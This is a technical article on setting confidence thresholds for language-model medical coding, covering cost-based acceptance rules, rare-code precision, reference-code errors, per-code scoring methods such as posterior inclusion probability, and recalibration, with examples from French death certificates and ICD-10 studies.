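| Threshold on the score | Errors accepted | Cost of errors | Records reviewed | Cost of review | Total |
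|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12 | $1,200 | 6,000 | $30,000 | $31,200 |
| 0.97 | 34 | $3,400 | 4,000 | $20,000 | $23,400 |
| 0.90 | 74 | $7,400 | 3,000 | $15,000 | $22,400 |
| 0.80 | 224 | $22,400 | 2,500 | $12,500 | $34,900 |
| 0.60 | 450 | $45,000 | 2,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |

An office that aimed for 97 percent precision would spend $12,500 more than necessary, because accepting the last 500 codes saves $2,500 in review costs but adds $15,000 in error costs.

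Review time varies widely. Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026), in *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, cite estimates of 7 to 8 minutes per case for professional coders in Scotland and more than half an hour for an average American inpatient. The model's suggestion may shorten reviews, and shorter reviews justify a stricter threshold. In a 13-week randomised trial with ten certified coders, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* found that AI assistance reduced coding time without loss of accuracy.

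The rule assumes that p is calibrated. If a review cost $20 instead of $5, the threshold would be 0.80. An office that treated the scores as probabilities would then accept the 500 codes scored between 0.80 and 0.90, although errors cost an average of $30 per code and a review only $20. Accepting them would cost $5,000 more than reviewing them. The office can avoid this by replacing the scores with the observed share of correct codes in each score band. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

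The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If a coder gets a reviewed record wrong with probability h, a review costs r + he and the condition becomes

p > 1 − r/e − h

With h = 0.10, the threshold in the $5 example falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Reviewer errors also affect the final statistics. At a score threshold of 0.90, the 7,000 accepted codes contain 74 errors, and coders who are wrong one time in ten would leave 300 errors in the 3,000 they review.

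The value of h is hard to know. Deferred records tend to be difficult, so coders may make more errors on them than their usual error rate suggests. The model's suggestion can also mislead the coder. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Medical coders may behave differently, but they will see many wrong suggestions because the threshold sends them the records on which the model tends to fail. In the invented example, 61 percent of the suggestions in the review queue are wrong at a threshold of 0.90. An office could test whether its coders do better on these records if they code them before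 seeing the model's answer.

Staffing may limit the choice of threshold more than the rule suggests. An office that can review only 2,000 of the 10,000 certificates has to accept the rest, which means a threshold of 0.60 and 450 errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets limits on both errors and reviews when choosing a threshold. It argues that if no threshold meets all the limits, the system does not qualify for automatic use, and the office should not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

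The workload also includes spot checks on accepted codes. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) compared audit rates in simulations based on fraud data. On one dataset, auditing 10 percent of the automated cases led to human review of 23.2 percent of all cases, the lowest total. Auditing 5 percent raised the total to 27.0 percent, because the system had too little evidence to justify automating as many cases. At an audit rate of 30 percent, the audits became the main burden and the total was 37.6 percent.

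### Pooled targets and rare codes

Precision can be calculated for each code separately or for all codes together. If the system accepts code c in nₖ(c) records and is right in t(c) of them, then

precision for code c = t(c) / nₖ(c)

pooled precision = Σ t(c) / Σ nₖ(c)

where both sums run over all codes. The pooled figure is an average of the separate ones, weighted by how often the system accepts each code, so common codes dominate it.

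Suppose the 7,000 codes accepted at a threshold of 0.90 include 100 uses of rare codes, and 40 of these are wrong. The other 6,900 codes contain 34 errors.

| Accepted codes | Number | Errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 6,900 | 34 | 99.5% |
| Rare | 100 | 40 | 60.0% |
| All | 7,000 | 74 | 98.9% |

The system easily meets a pooled target of 98 percent, even though two in five of its rare codes are wrong. The good overall figure would not help a researcher who studies one of the rare diseases.

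Precision for each code still does not reveal the opposite mistake, in which the model gives a common code to a patient with a rare disease. If it does this 50 times among 3,000 uses of the common code, that code's precision falls by less than 2 percentage points, but the rare disease might lose most of its recorded deaths. To find these errors, the office has to group the accepted records by reference code as well as by the model's code.

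Gan and colleagues criticise single thresholds because codes differ in how common they are and in how serious a mistake is. They found that several studies used 0.5 for every code without justification. The same score can also indicate different levels of reliability in different categories. In *RadAnnotate*, a threshold of 0.91 gave 97.8 percent precision for findings that the radiologist reported as present, while a stricter threshold of 0.95 gave only 92.9 percent for findings reported as absent.

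Rare categories also make overall accuracy a misleading target. If a condition occurs in one record in a thousand, a model that never reports it is right 99.9 percent of the time. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, faced this problem when they used a model to find events such as medical emergencies in Texas police reports on road crashes. They therefore based the amount of human review on the records the model flagged, leaving out the great majority in which it found nothing.

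A separate threshold for each code would solve the problem, but most codes have too few test records to set one. Twenty correct examples, for instance, are far too few to establish 97 percent precision. A practical compromise is to set thresholds for larger groups, such as ICD chapters, and send every code below a minimum frequency to a person. The cost rule can also vary by group. If a review costs $5, a group where each error costs $500 needs a threshold of 0.99, while the others need 0.95.

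### An early demonstration on French death certificates

In *Neural translation and automated recognition of ICD10 medical entities from natural language*, Falissard, Morgand and colleagues (2020) applied a threshold to generated medical codes well before today's language models. They worked at CépiDc, the French centre for statistics on causes of death, and used about 3 million death certificates from 2011 to 2016. A journal version followed in 2022.

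They treated coding as translation from French into ICD-10. The model read all the lines of a death certificate, the person's age and sex, the year of death, and whether the certificate was on paper or electronic. It then wrote up to 20 codes in sequence. The order mattered because the WHO rules for finding the underlying cause of death depend on it.

The final system was an ensemble of seven translation models. Combining their probabilities at every step would have taken too much computing power, so each model generated its own sequence of codes, and the system kept the sequence that agreed most with the others on average. Its confidence score was the average of the models' scores, so the result is not a direct test of one model's sequence log-probability. The annex does not specify whether each model scored its own sequence or the chosen one. If each scored its own, the average could be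 high even when the models disagreed.

On certificates held out of training, the ensemble had a precision of 0.949, a recall of 0.937 and an F-measure (F1) of 0.943. On electronic certificates alone, the F-measure was 0.952, compared with 0.825 for the best earlier system on comparable data.

Falissard and colleagues then varied the threshold in steps of 0.01 and plotted the F-measure of the accepted certificates against the share rejected. A threshold of about 0.5 accepted 80 percent of the certificates with an F-measure above 0.98. The journal version gives the F-measure as 0.98 and mistakenly describes the accepted certificates as those scoring below 0.5.

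Neither version reports how well the model did on the rejected fifth, but the other figures allow an estimate. The F-measure equals twice the number of correct codes divided by the number of codes written plus the number of reference codes. The overall value is therefore an average of the values for the two groups, weighted by how many codes each contains. If accepted and rejected certificates have equally many codes, the F-measure of the rejected fifth is about

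(0.943 − 0.8 × 0.98) / 0.2 = 0.80

The rejected certificates probably have more codes, because longer sequences tend to score lower. If they contain 30 percent of all codes, the estimate rises to 0.86. In both cases, the rejected fifth contains more than 70 percent of the errors. Most of its codes are still correct, so the coders would confirm more codes than they changed.

*A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* (Ning, Yu and Zhang, 2016) allows a rough check of the calculation above because it reports results for both accepted and rejected diagnoses. The researchers matched 16,330 hospital diagnoses to standard descriptions and used text similarity as the confidence score. Their threshold accepted 79.4 percent of the diagnoses, with an F-measure of 0.974. From the overall F-measure of 0.911, the calculation gives 0.67 for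 the rejected diagnoses, close to the reported 0.691.

The F-measure combines precision and recall, so a value of 0.98 could mean 99 percent precision and 97 percent recall, or the reverse, and an office worried about wrong codes would want to know which. It is also calculated over codes rather than certificates, so fewer than 98 percent of the accepted certificates may be free of errors.

Falissard and colleagues' curve shows good ranking but does not establish good calibration, because halving every score would give the same curve, with a threshold of 0.25 in place of 0.5. They concluded, however, that the curve "strongly indicates good score calibration".

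The pooled results also conceal large differences between types of death. Before any threshold, the precision and recall for five chapters of the ICD were:

| Chapter | Share of all codes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases of the circulatory system | 22.4% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| Cancers and other tumours | 15.9% | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| External causes | 2.57% | 83.4% | 76.5% |
| Injury and poisoning | 2.07% | 86.0% | 80.2% |
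| Pregnancy and childbirth | 0.0056% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The published curve covers all chapters together, so it is unclear how far the threshold of 0.5 improved the weak chapters. Falissard and colleagues suggest that a person could check every certificate on which the model writes a pregnancy code. This would take little time because such certificates are rare. It would catch codes the model wrote wrongly, but not the pregnancy codes it missed, which matter just as much for counting maternal deaths. France's later production system relies on a learned confidence score.

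### What counts as a correct code

All these results treat a code as wrong if it differs from the reference code, but reference codes contain mistakes. To see how much this affected their results, Falissard and colleagues randomly selected 99 test certificates on which the model and the database disagreed about at least one code. The doctor with the final say on mortality coding in France then recoded each certificate without seeing the model's codes or the database's.

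The database had an F-measure of 0.891 against the doctor's codes, and the model had 0.894. Much of this agreement came from codes that the model and the database shared, so the journal version recalculated both scores without them. The database then scored 0.483 and the model 0.431. The model was therefore nearly as close to the doctor as the database was on the disputed codes, and many of its apparent errors were not errors.

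Unreadable handwriting explains part of the disagreement. Clerks typed an exclamation mark for words they could not read, but human coders could often work out the word or ask the certifying doctor. The database therefore contained codes with no basis in the text that the model and the expert saw. On the 16 percent of certificates where this caused the disagreement, the model's F-measure against the expert was 0.974.

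The database did better than the model on fully readable certificates. The 2020 version gives 0.909 for the database and 0.877 for the model. With shared codes removed, the figures appear to be 0.613 and 0.370. The published captions assign the second pair to the full sample, but the text and the wider confidence intervals fit the smaller, readable group. The difference suggests that the model's errors on readable certificates were mostly real. Avoiding some of them required general knowledge, such as inferring that a person found dead at the foot of a staircase had probably fallen.

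The effect of reference errors on measured precision depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes. Suppose the accepted codes are truly 99 percent right, and 3 percent of the reference codes are wrong for unrelated reasons, such as typing errors. A correct code then matches its reference 97 percent of the time, so the measured precision is about

0.99 × 0.97 = 0.96

The remaining 1 percent of codes will rarely match a wrong reference by chance. Even a perfect model would have a measured precision of only 0.97 on these records. An office with a target of 0.98 could not reach it at any threshold, and raising the threshold to try would send thousands of correct codes for review.

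Errors that the model has copied from its training data, such as an overused I50.9, instead make measured precision higher than true precision. Suppose the model and the reference have the same wrong code on 3 percent of the accepted records, and the model alone is wrong on another 1 percent. Measured precision is then 0.99, but true precision is 0.96. The French experiment could not detect such errors because it included only certificates on which the model and the database disagreed.

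Missing reference codes can distort the results much more than wrong ones. Edin and colleagues trained a classifier on hospital records from 1.8 million patients in eastern Denmark and tested it on 270,000 others. It did poorly on conditions that coders usually record as secondary diagnoses, so the researchers examined three of these. They lowered the threshold and, for each condition, read 50 of the records that the model had flagged and the coder had not. Between 76 and 86 percent of these should have had the code.

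The table combines their counts with the results of the manual checks. The last column assumes that the coders were right whenever they recorded the condition, and that the 50 records were typical.

| Condition | Threshold | Recorded cases found | Unrecorded cases flagged | Precision against coders' records | Estimated true precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts and self-harm | 0.05 | 251 of 389 | 917 | 21% | 89% |
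| Overweight and obesity | 0.1 | 3,828 of 4,870 | 6,551 | 37% | 85% |
| Hypertension | 0.1 | 20,219 of 23,510 | 25,529 | 44% | 91% |

An office that relied on the coders' records would have rejected all three thresholds as far too low. The estimates are rough, partly because not every condition mentioned in the notes should be coded, but they are too far above the measured values for sampling error to explain the gap.

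Missing codes in the records affected the model's scores as well as the test. At the standard threshold, the model found only 21.3 percent of the recorded cases of suicidal behaviour, even though it was relying on the right words in the notes. Edin and colleagues think it had learned to give these cases low scores because coders often left them out. If coders record a condition in only one case in five, a model that accurately predicts their behaviour will give a score of 0.2 to a case where the condition is clearly present, and a threshold of 0.5 will reject it. A generative model trained on the same records would probably leave the code out, so there would be no score for it and lowering the threshold would not recover it.

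The Danish team attributes the omissions mainly to time pressure and to a payment system that rewards few secondary diagnoses. Danish emergency departments recorded a median of two codes per patient, compared with fourteen at one hospital in Boston. Coders also assigned codes that the notes did not clearly support. Of 50 cases that coders had marked as heart failure but the model scored low, only 19 had clear evidence of it in the notes. A model cannot find a diagnosis that is missing from the notes, so its measured recall on such records is too low.

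Rafe and Das found a similar pattern in crash reports, where the official coded fields often omit events that the police officer describes in the text. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their model's kappa was typically 0.26 lower against the coded fields than against people who had read the same reports.

An office can estimate true precision by having an experienced coder recode a random sample of accepted records without seeing the model's code or the reference. The sample has to include records on which the model and the reference agree, because copied errors occur in those records. To find missing codes, the coder also has to read the whole record, not just check the codes already on it.

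## Confidence for each code in a list

A hospital record may need ten or more codes, and one score for the whole list cannot show which of them a coder should check. If nine codes have a probability of 0.99 each and the tenth has 0.5, the whole list has a probability of 0.46, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject all ten. With a separate score for each code, the system could accept the first nine and send the coder only the tenth.

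A coder who has to check even one code must still read much of the record, so automatically accepting nine codes out of ten doesn't save nine tenths of the coder's time. Payment can also depend on the combination of codes, and a list of codes that each pass the confidence threshold may still lack one that changes the bill.

### The code's own tokens

The cheapest score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that spell one code and leaves out the rest of the list:

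s(cᵢ) = Πₜ p(token t of cᵢ | x, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, earlier tokens of cᵢ)

This takes a single run of the model. The drawback is that the score treats every code written earlier as given.

Suppose a note leaves it unclear whether a patient with type 2 diabetes also has kidney disease. The model writes E11.22, for diabetes with chronic kidney disease, with a probability of 0.6. It then adds N18.30, for the stage of the kidney disease, with a probability of 0.99, because the coding rules require a stage code after E11.22. If it had written E11.9, for diabetes without complications, it would have added N18.30 with a probability of only 0.1. Its overall probability for N18.30 is therefore 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.63. A threshold of 0.9 would accept N18.30 because the model wrote it with a probability of 0.99, and defer E11.22 at 0.6, although both codes depend on the same uncertain diagnosis.

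Ma and colleagues found two further problems in their study of emotion labels and similar tasks. The probabilities looked much the same whether the model was about to stop or to write another label, so they were little help in detecting an incomplete list. The second label in a list was less accurate on average than the first, even though the model usually gave both a probability near 1.

They tried scoring each label by the highest probability it reached at any step, then summed the gaps between the model's probabilities and the share of human annotators who chose each label. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the total gap on emotions was 1.27, compared with 1.31 when they treated every label the model wrote as certain. On moral judgements it was 0.92, compared with 1.07. After supervised fine-tuning, using the probabilities reduced the gap from 0.80 to 0.72 on emotions and from 0.57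 to 0.54 on moral judgements. On these tasks, the token probabilities added little information beyond whether the model had written a label.

### Adding up the outputs that contain a code

A beam search returns several complete lists, and a code that appears in nearly all the probable ones is safer than a code that appears in only one. Posterior inclusion probability turns this into a number. It weights each list by its probability and adds up the weights of the lists that contain the code:

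P(c|x) = Σₖ wₖ · 1[c ∈ yₖ] / Σₖ wₖ

Here yₖ is the k-th output in the n-best list, wₖ is its probability, and 1[c ∈ yₖ] equals 1 if that output contains the code c and 0 if it doesn't. Take an n-best list of three outputs:

| Output | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| E11.22, N18.30, I50.21 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| E11.22, N18.30, I50.22 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| E11.9, I50.21 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

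E11.22 and N18.30 appear in the first two outputs, so each scores 0.875. I50.21 scores 0.75, I50.22 scores 0.25 and E11.9 scores 0.125. The doubt about the kidney disease now lowers the scores of both codes that depend on it. The scores add up to 2.875, which is the average number of codes per output, weighted by probability, so several codes can score near 1. If the n-best list contains the same codes in different orders, the probabilities of those outputs are also added together.

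The calculation ignores every output outside the n-best list. In the example, the three outputs account for 0.80 of the model's probability, so the true inclusion probability of E11.22 could be from 0.70, if no other output contains it, to 0.90, if they all do. This range can be much wider on a long and difficult record. If the n-best list covers only 0.30 of the probability and every output in it contains the same code, that code scores 1, although the model may give it a probability as low as 0.30. A system should store the total probability of the n-best list with the scores, or use the lower end of the range as the score.

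An earlier form of the method came from Hashimoto, Naim and Raman (2022), in *How Does Beam Search improve Span-Level Confidence Estimation in Generative Sequence Labeling?* Their model marked phrases in a sentence and labelled them, for instance as the location in a request for a restaurant. The table gives the expected calibration error for labelled phrases, where lower is better:

| Task | Phrase's own tokens | Top five outputs |
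|---|---|---|
| Restaurant requests | 0.119 | 0.023 |
| Named entities | 0.075 | 0.030 |
| Voice-assistant commands | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| Virtual-assistant requests | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Travel requests | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Grammatical phrases | 0.026 | 0.020 |

In one restaurant request, the model wrongly marked "in the area" as the location, while the annotators had marked only "area". The phrase's confidence score was 0.87 when calculated from its own tokens, but 0.63 when calculated from the top five outputs, because only two of them contained it.

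Using ten outputs instead of five increased the error on every task except the grammatical one, which has about twelve phrases per sentence and did roughly as well as before. On voice-assistant commands, the error rose from 0.041 to 0.068. In theory, ten outputs come closer to the model's own inclusion probability, so that probability was probably miscalibrated. Hashimoto and colleagues got better results by matching the number of outputs to the number of labelled phrases in the best output, which cut the error on voice-assistant commands to 0.022. A medical coding system would need to tune the size of the n-best list on its own records.

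Calibration error doesn't measure how well the scores rank codes. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, measured ranking in content moderation, where a model lists the safety rules that a text breaks. They explored many likely continuations and, for each label, added up the probabilities of those containing it. On about 2,300 synthetic texts, the AUC-ROC for Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, was 0.777 using the probability of the label's own token and 0.906 using the sum. For a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.876 and 0.934. On a public dataset, using the sum raised the AUC-ROC from 0.640 to 0.805 for Llama Guard 3 and from 0.677 to 0.809 for the general model.

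These gains probably overstate the benefit for codes that the model has written. The AUC-ROC covered every label, including those missing from the model's single answer, which have no token probability. The sum can still score those labels, so part of the improvement probably comes from finding omitted labels. That is also useful, and the F1 for Llama Guard 3 rose from 0.701 to 0.768.

### CPTCoder and the end-of-list token

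Wang, Shangguan and colleagues applied posterior inclusion probability to procedure billing in *CPTCoder*. They gave each of 365 CPT codes its own token, so the model generates a code such as 99213 in one step instead of digit by digit. The system had micro-F1 scores of 0.61 and 0.51 in two evaluations. Near-miss errors, in which the system predicts a code close to the right one, fell from 26.2 to 17.1 percent of predicted codes.

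One token per code avoids the problems of averaging and makes the probabilities of alternative codes easy to compare. But 365 codes are only a small part of CPT. The model also has to learn each new token from examples, and rare or newly added codes would have few or none.

Wang, Shangguan and colleagues warn that their scores are not calibrated. Another problem is that the formula, as printed, weights each output only by the probabilities of its code tokens. It leaves out the separators between codes and the token that ends the list, so the weights don't include the model's probabilities of continuing or ending the list.

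Consider a model that writes code A with a probability of 0.9. After A, it ends the list with a probability of 0.02 and writes a separator with 0.98. After the separator, it writes B with a probability of 0.9, and then ends the list with 0.95. If the n-best list contains both [A] and [A, B], the two ways of weighting them give very different scores for B:

| Output | Code tokens only | All tokens |
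|---|---|---|
| [A] | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 |
| [A, B] | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.754 |
| Score for B | 0.81 / 1.71 = 0.47 | 0.754 / 0.772 = 0.98 |

The model almost never stops after A, yet the printed formula makes the one-code list look more probable than the two-code list, because every extra code multiplies the list's weight by a number no greater than 1. With these two outputs, B could never score above 0.5, however high a probability the model gave it.

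The effect grows with the length of the list. Suppose a model is almost certain of five codes, and the n-best list contains the full list and the four versions that stop early. If only code tokens are counted, all five outputs have a weight close to 1. The first code then scores 1.0, the second 0.8, the third 0.6, the fourth 0.4 and the fifth 0.2. If the model writes codes in numerical order, a threshold would systematically reject the high-numbered ones.

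Beam search often hides the problem because it normally ranks outputs by all their tokens. The list [A], with a full probability of 0.018, enters the n-best list only if fewer than n outputs rank above it. On a difficult record, many plausible alternatives keep the early-stopping lists out. On an easy record, the model has one strong answer, so the remaining places go to unlikely outputs, including lists that stop too soon. The formula can therefore give low scores to the codes best suited to automatic acceptance.

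The correction takes no extra computation, because the beam search has already calculated the full probability of each output. The software behind *CPTCoder* may apply it even though the printed formula doesn't. Anyone who reuses the formula should check whether their scores include the correction, for example by plotting the scores of correct codes against their position in the list.

*Koa-decision* suggests avoiding the list by training a model to spread its probability over the tokens of all the labels that apply, so that one step gives every label a score. The paper doesn't give a rule for deciding which labels to accept, and that rule would be hard to set. The scores have to add up to 1, so ten equally certain codes would get 0.1 each, and a single certain code would get 1. The threshold would have to depend on the number of codes, which nobody knows in advance.

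### A multiple-choice question for each term

ALIGN, the 2024 system that Seedat and colleagues built for clinical trial data, uses a separate multiple-choice question for each term. Each term is a short entry, such as the name of a medicine or a past illness, so each question has one answer. A hospital note would first need to be split into separate diagnoses.

For each term, ALIGN collects candidate codes from a search by meaning, a search by keyword and the language model's own suggestions. In a second prompt, the model compares each candidate with its official description and removes those that don't fit. This step removed 31 to 53 percent of candidates, depending on their source. The model then reasons about the remaining options, the last of which is "None", and answers with one letter.

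The program adds 100 to the raw score of each permitted letter so that the model chooses only among them. Because the increase is the same for each letter, their relative probabilities don't change. The program then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1, calculates their entropy, and sends the terms with the highest entropy to a person. However, the model writes out its reasoning before giving the letter, which can make the letter's probability misleading.

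Seedat and colleagues tested ALIGN on ten rheumatoid arthritis trials and twelve lupus trials. On medical history, ALIGN with GPT-4o-mini found the right MedDRA group at the most detailed level tested for 86.7 percent of arthritis terms and 90.2 percent of lupus terms. A simpler system that searched for codes and had the model pick one did about as well, with 87.2 and 89.6 percent. On medicines, the simpler system reached 65.3 and 66.3 percent, compared with 72 to 73 percent for ALIGN.

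When ALIGN deferred about 30 percent of the medicines, overall accuracy reached roughly 90 percent. This figure counts every deferred term as correct, because Seedat and colleagues assumed that the human coders made no mistakes. The accuracy of the automatically accepted codes must then have been about

(0.90 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.86

Deferring 30 percent at random would have given an overall accuracy of about 81 percent under the same assumption. The entropy score was therefore useful, but about one in seven accepted codes was still wrong.

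In 75 to 83 percent of all remaining errors, the right code was not among the options in the multiple-choice question. The options included the right code for only 79.2 percent of the arthritis medicines and 77.9 percent of the lupus medicines. When the right code was included, the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time. Using GPT-4o, a larger model, raised the share of medicines with the right code among the options to only 82.3 percent for arthritis and 84.3 percent for lupus.

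The "None" option should catch these cases, but it can also reduce accuracy. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) tested 28 language models on multiple-choice questions with and without a "none of the above" option. Accuracy was lower with the option, regardless of model size.

Longer lists of options can also lower accuracy. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which tested up to 640 options, accuracy fell steadily as the number grew. Reasoning, self-criticism and pairwise comparison did not prevent the decline. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score of the right option dropped much faster than the scores of the wrong ones. A threshold tuned on questions with six options would therefore probably reject too many correct codes on questions with sixty.

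More recent systems generate the candidate codes differently. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) uses a trained model to propose ICD codes and calls a language model only for selected records. It also tracks how often the language model answers with a code not on the list, an error that cannot occur when answers are single letters.

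In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) let a model write codes freely, then look up each code's neighbours in ICD-10-CM. These include codes with the same parent or grandparent and codes that the official index links to it. A language model then picks the best match from their descriptions. In one case, a patient had pain in the left knee, but the first model wrote M25.561, the code for pain in the right knee. The second step chose the code for the left knee, M25.562, from the neighbours.

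The test used 120 outpatient notes that two experts had coded. The table gives F1 out of 100. The last column shows what F1 would have been if the second step had always picked the right code when it was available.

| Model that wrote the codes | As written | After choosing among neighbours | With perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
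| Claude Haiku 3, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |

The second step improved the weaker models but hardly changed the stronger ones, probably because it can also replace correct codes with wrong ones. In a separate test, it picked the right code 82.2 percent of the time when all the neighbours were on the list. At that rate, it would replace about 18 of every 100 correct codes with a wrong neighbour, so it would have to fix at least as many errors to break even. An office could avoid this by keeping the original code and reviewing it when the two steps disagree, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

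### Writing too many codes and filtering them

Another approach lets the model list far too many codes, then removes the wrong ones in a second step. *Surpassing GPT-4 Medical Coding with a Two-Stage Approach* (Yang, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind, LLM-codex. GPT-4 read each hospital record in segments, listed every code that might apply, and picked out sentences that supported each code. A small neural network, trained on 1,000 coded records, then scored each code against its evidence.

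On the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III, an older version of the public hospital dataset, GPT-4's first list had a recall of 0.792 and a precision of 0.233. After the evidence step and the trained verifier, recall was 0.638 and precision 0.587. For every 1,000 reference codes, the first list contained about 2,600 wrong codes and the final list about 450. The later steps removed 83 percent of the wrong codes, but also 19 percent of the correct ones (154 of 792).

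The verifier's score can serve as the confidence score for each code. Its advantage is that the verifier learned from human coding decisions, while GPT-4 worked from a prompt and a single example. But a precision of 0.587 is far too low for automatic acceptance, and Yang and colleagues did not report how much a stricter threshold would raise it.

*KREL* (2026) uses a language model as the verifier. The model rates each candidate as supported, possible or not supported by the note, and the system keeps the first two groups. An office could accept the supported codes and send the possible ones to a coder, but with only three ratings it could not set a threshold stricter than "supported".

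A language model's own check may not filter out many wrong codes. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, gave six models tools for searching the ICD-10-CM index, reading the official entry for a code and consulting the coding guidelines. Each model examined between 63,000 and 178,000 candidates and submitted less than 4 percent of them. Only 36 to 56 percent of the submitted codes were correct. The models had checked the official entry for between 74 and 95 percent of the wrong codes before submitting them.

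Part of the explanation may be that an official entry defines a code but doesn't show whether a coder would assign it to this patient. The guidelines restrict codes to conditions that affected the patient's care, and deciding which conditions did so takes judgement. The verifier in LLM-codex could learn some of that judgement from coded records.

For all six models, correct codes tended to come up earlier in the search than incorrect ones. The reported effect sizes correspond to an AUC-ROC of about 0.60 to 0.65, so search order is too weak to use alone, but it is easy to record and could be one input to a better score.

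### What each method does to recall

The choice of method limits the maximum recall, because a code without a score cannot pass any threshold.

| Method | Codes that get a score | How it loses correct codes | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code's own tokens | Those in one output | The model leaves them out | Almost none |
| Posterior inclusion probability | Those in any output on the n-best list | No output on the list contains them | A beam search |
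| Multiple choice | The candidates for each term | The search misses them, or an early filter removes them | A search and several model calls per term |
| Choosing among neighbours | Each written code and its neighbours | The model wrote nothing close to them, or the second step replaces them | One model call per written code |
| Writing too many codes and filtering | Everything in the first, long list | The verifier rejects them | Many model calls, then a verifier |

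Posterior inclusion probability can recover a code that the best output lacks. Suppose the best output has a weight of 0.4 and omits a code, while two others, with weights of 0.3 each, contain it. The code scores 0.6, so a system could include it by considering every code in the n-best list rather than only those in the best output.

Looking up neighbouring codes can correct a near miss, such as a code for the right knee instead of the left, but it cannot add a diagnosis that the model overlooked completely. Over-generation is better for those omissions, provided the verifier is good enough to keep the extra correct codes.

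Some codes are hard for every method because nothing in the note prompts a search for them. For injuries, the ICD-10-CM guidelines require additional codes for how and where the injury happened. Yock and colleagues tested models on 153 records with such codes and traced each code the models missed. Depending on the type of code, 66 to 86 percent of the missed codes had never appeared in any search result, so no later check could have recovered them.

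A fixed procedure for finding candidates can fail on a whole category of codes while doing well on others. CodeSeeker, a system that follows fixed steps, had a micro-F1 of 0.56 on rare codes running on Claude Opus 4.6, against 0.23 for PLM-ICD. On the injury and external-cause codes, it scored between 0.01 and 0.03. An office that looked only at the confidence of the accepted codes would not notice this failure. When omissions are this regular, a simple rule, such as sending a coder every record that has an injury code but no external-cause code, may work better than any confidence score.

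## Learned confidence scores and their use in French death statistics

An office with reference codes can use them not only to choose a threshold but also to learn how to convert a raw score into a realistic probability, or how to combine the score with other signs that a code is doubtful. France's national death statistics have used a combined score of this kind starting with the 2018 data.

### Correcting the numbers

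Recalibration fits a function that converts a raw score into the share of codes that are correct at that score. The office needs held-out records for this, because a model is usually more accurate on its training records, and fitting the function on those would make the corrected probabilities too high.

Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling, first converts the raw probability p into log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)). It then fits two numbers, α and β, in the formula

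p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αz + β)))

where p̂ is the corrected probability. A program picks the α and β that make the observed pattern of right and wrong codes most likely. An α below 1 makes the scores less extreme, and β moves them all up or down.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, the softmax temperature T. If there are only two options, this is the same as logistic scaling with α = 1/T and β = 0.

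Isotonic regression requires only that a higher raw score never get a lower corrected probability, and it uses no fixed formula. It starts from the observed share of correct codes at each score. Wherever a score has a lower share than the next lower score, it gives both their combined average.

The table shows the results of all three methods on 400 invented held-out codes, 100 at each raw score. Temperature scaling here treats each score as a choice between the code and everything else.

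| Raw score | Correct out of 100 | Logistic | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The logistic fit gives α = 0.59 and β = −0.48. A raw score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60, so αz + β is 2.23 and the corrected probability is 0.90. The best temperature is 2.36. Isotonic regression merges the two middle rows because the codes scored 0.95 were right slightly less often than those scored 0.90.

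Temperature scaling has only one number to adjust, so it can't match both ends of the table. Isotonic regression follows the data closely, including chance variation. The difference between 74 and 72 correct codes could easily be chance, yet isotonic regression merges the two groups, and the office can no longer separate scores of 0.90 from scores of 0.95. If the dozen highest-scoring codes all happen to be right, isotonic regression gives them a probability of 1.

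Logistic scaling needs fewer records, but its results depend on the shape of the curve. In this example, a corrected probability of 0.97 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.999. None of the 400 codes scored that high, so the office would have no evidence at that threshold.

### Why better ranking needs more information

Logistic scaling with a positive α never changes the order of the scores. A threshold on the corrected scores therefore accepts the same codes as the matching threshold on the raw scores, and coverage at 97 or 99 percent precision does not change. Isotonic regression can create ties but cannot reverse the order. The correction still matters if the office uses Chow's rule, which needs realistic probabilities.

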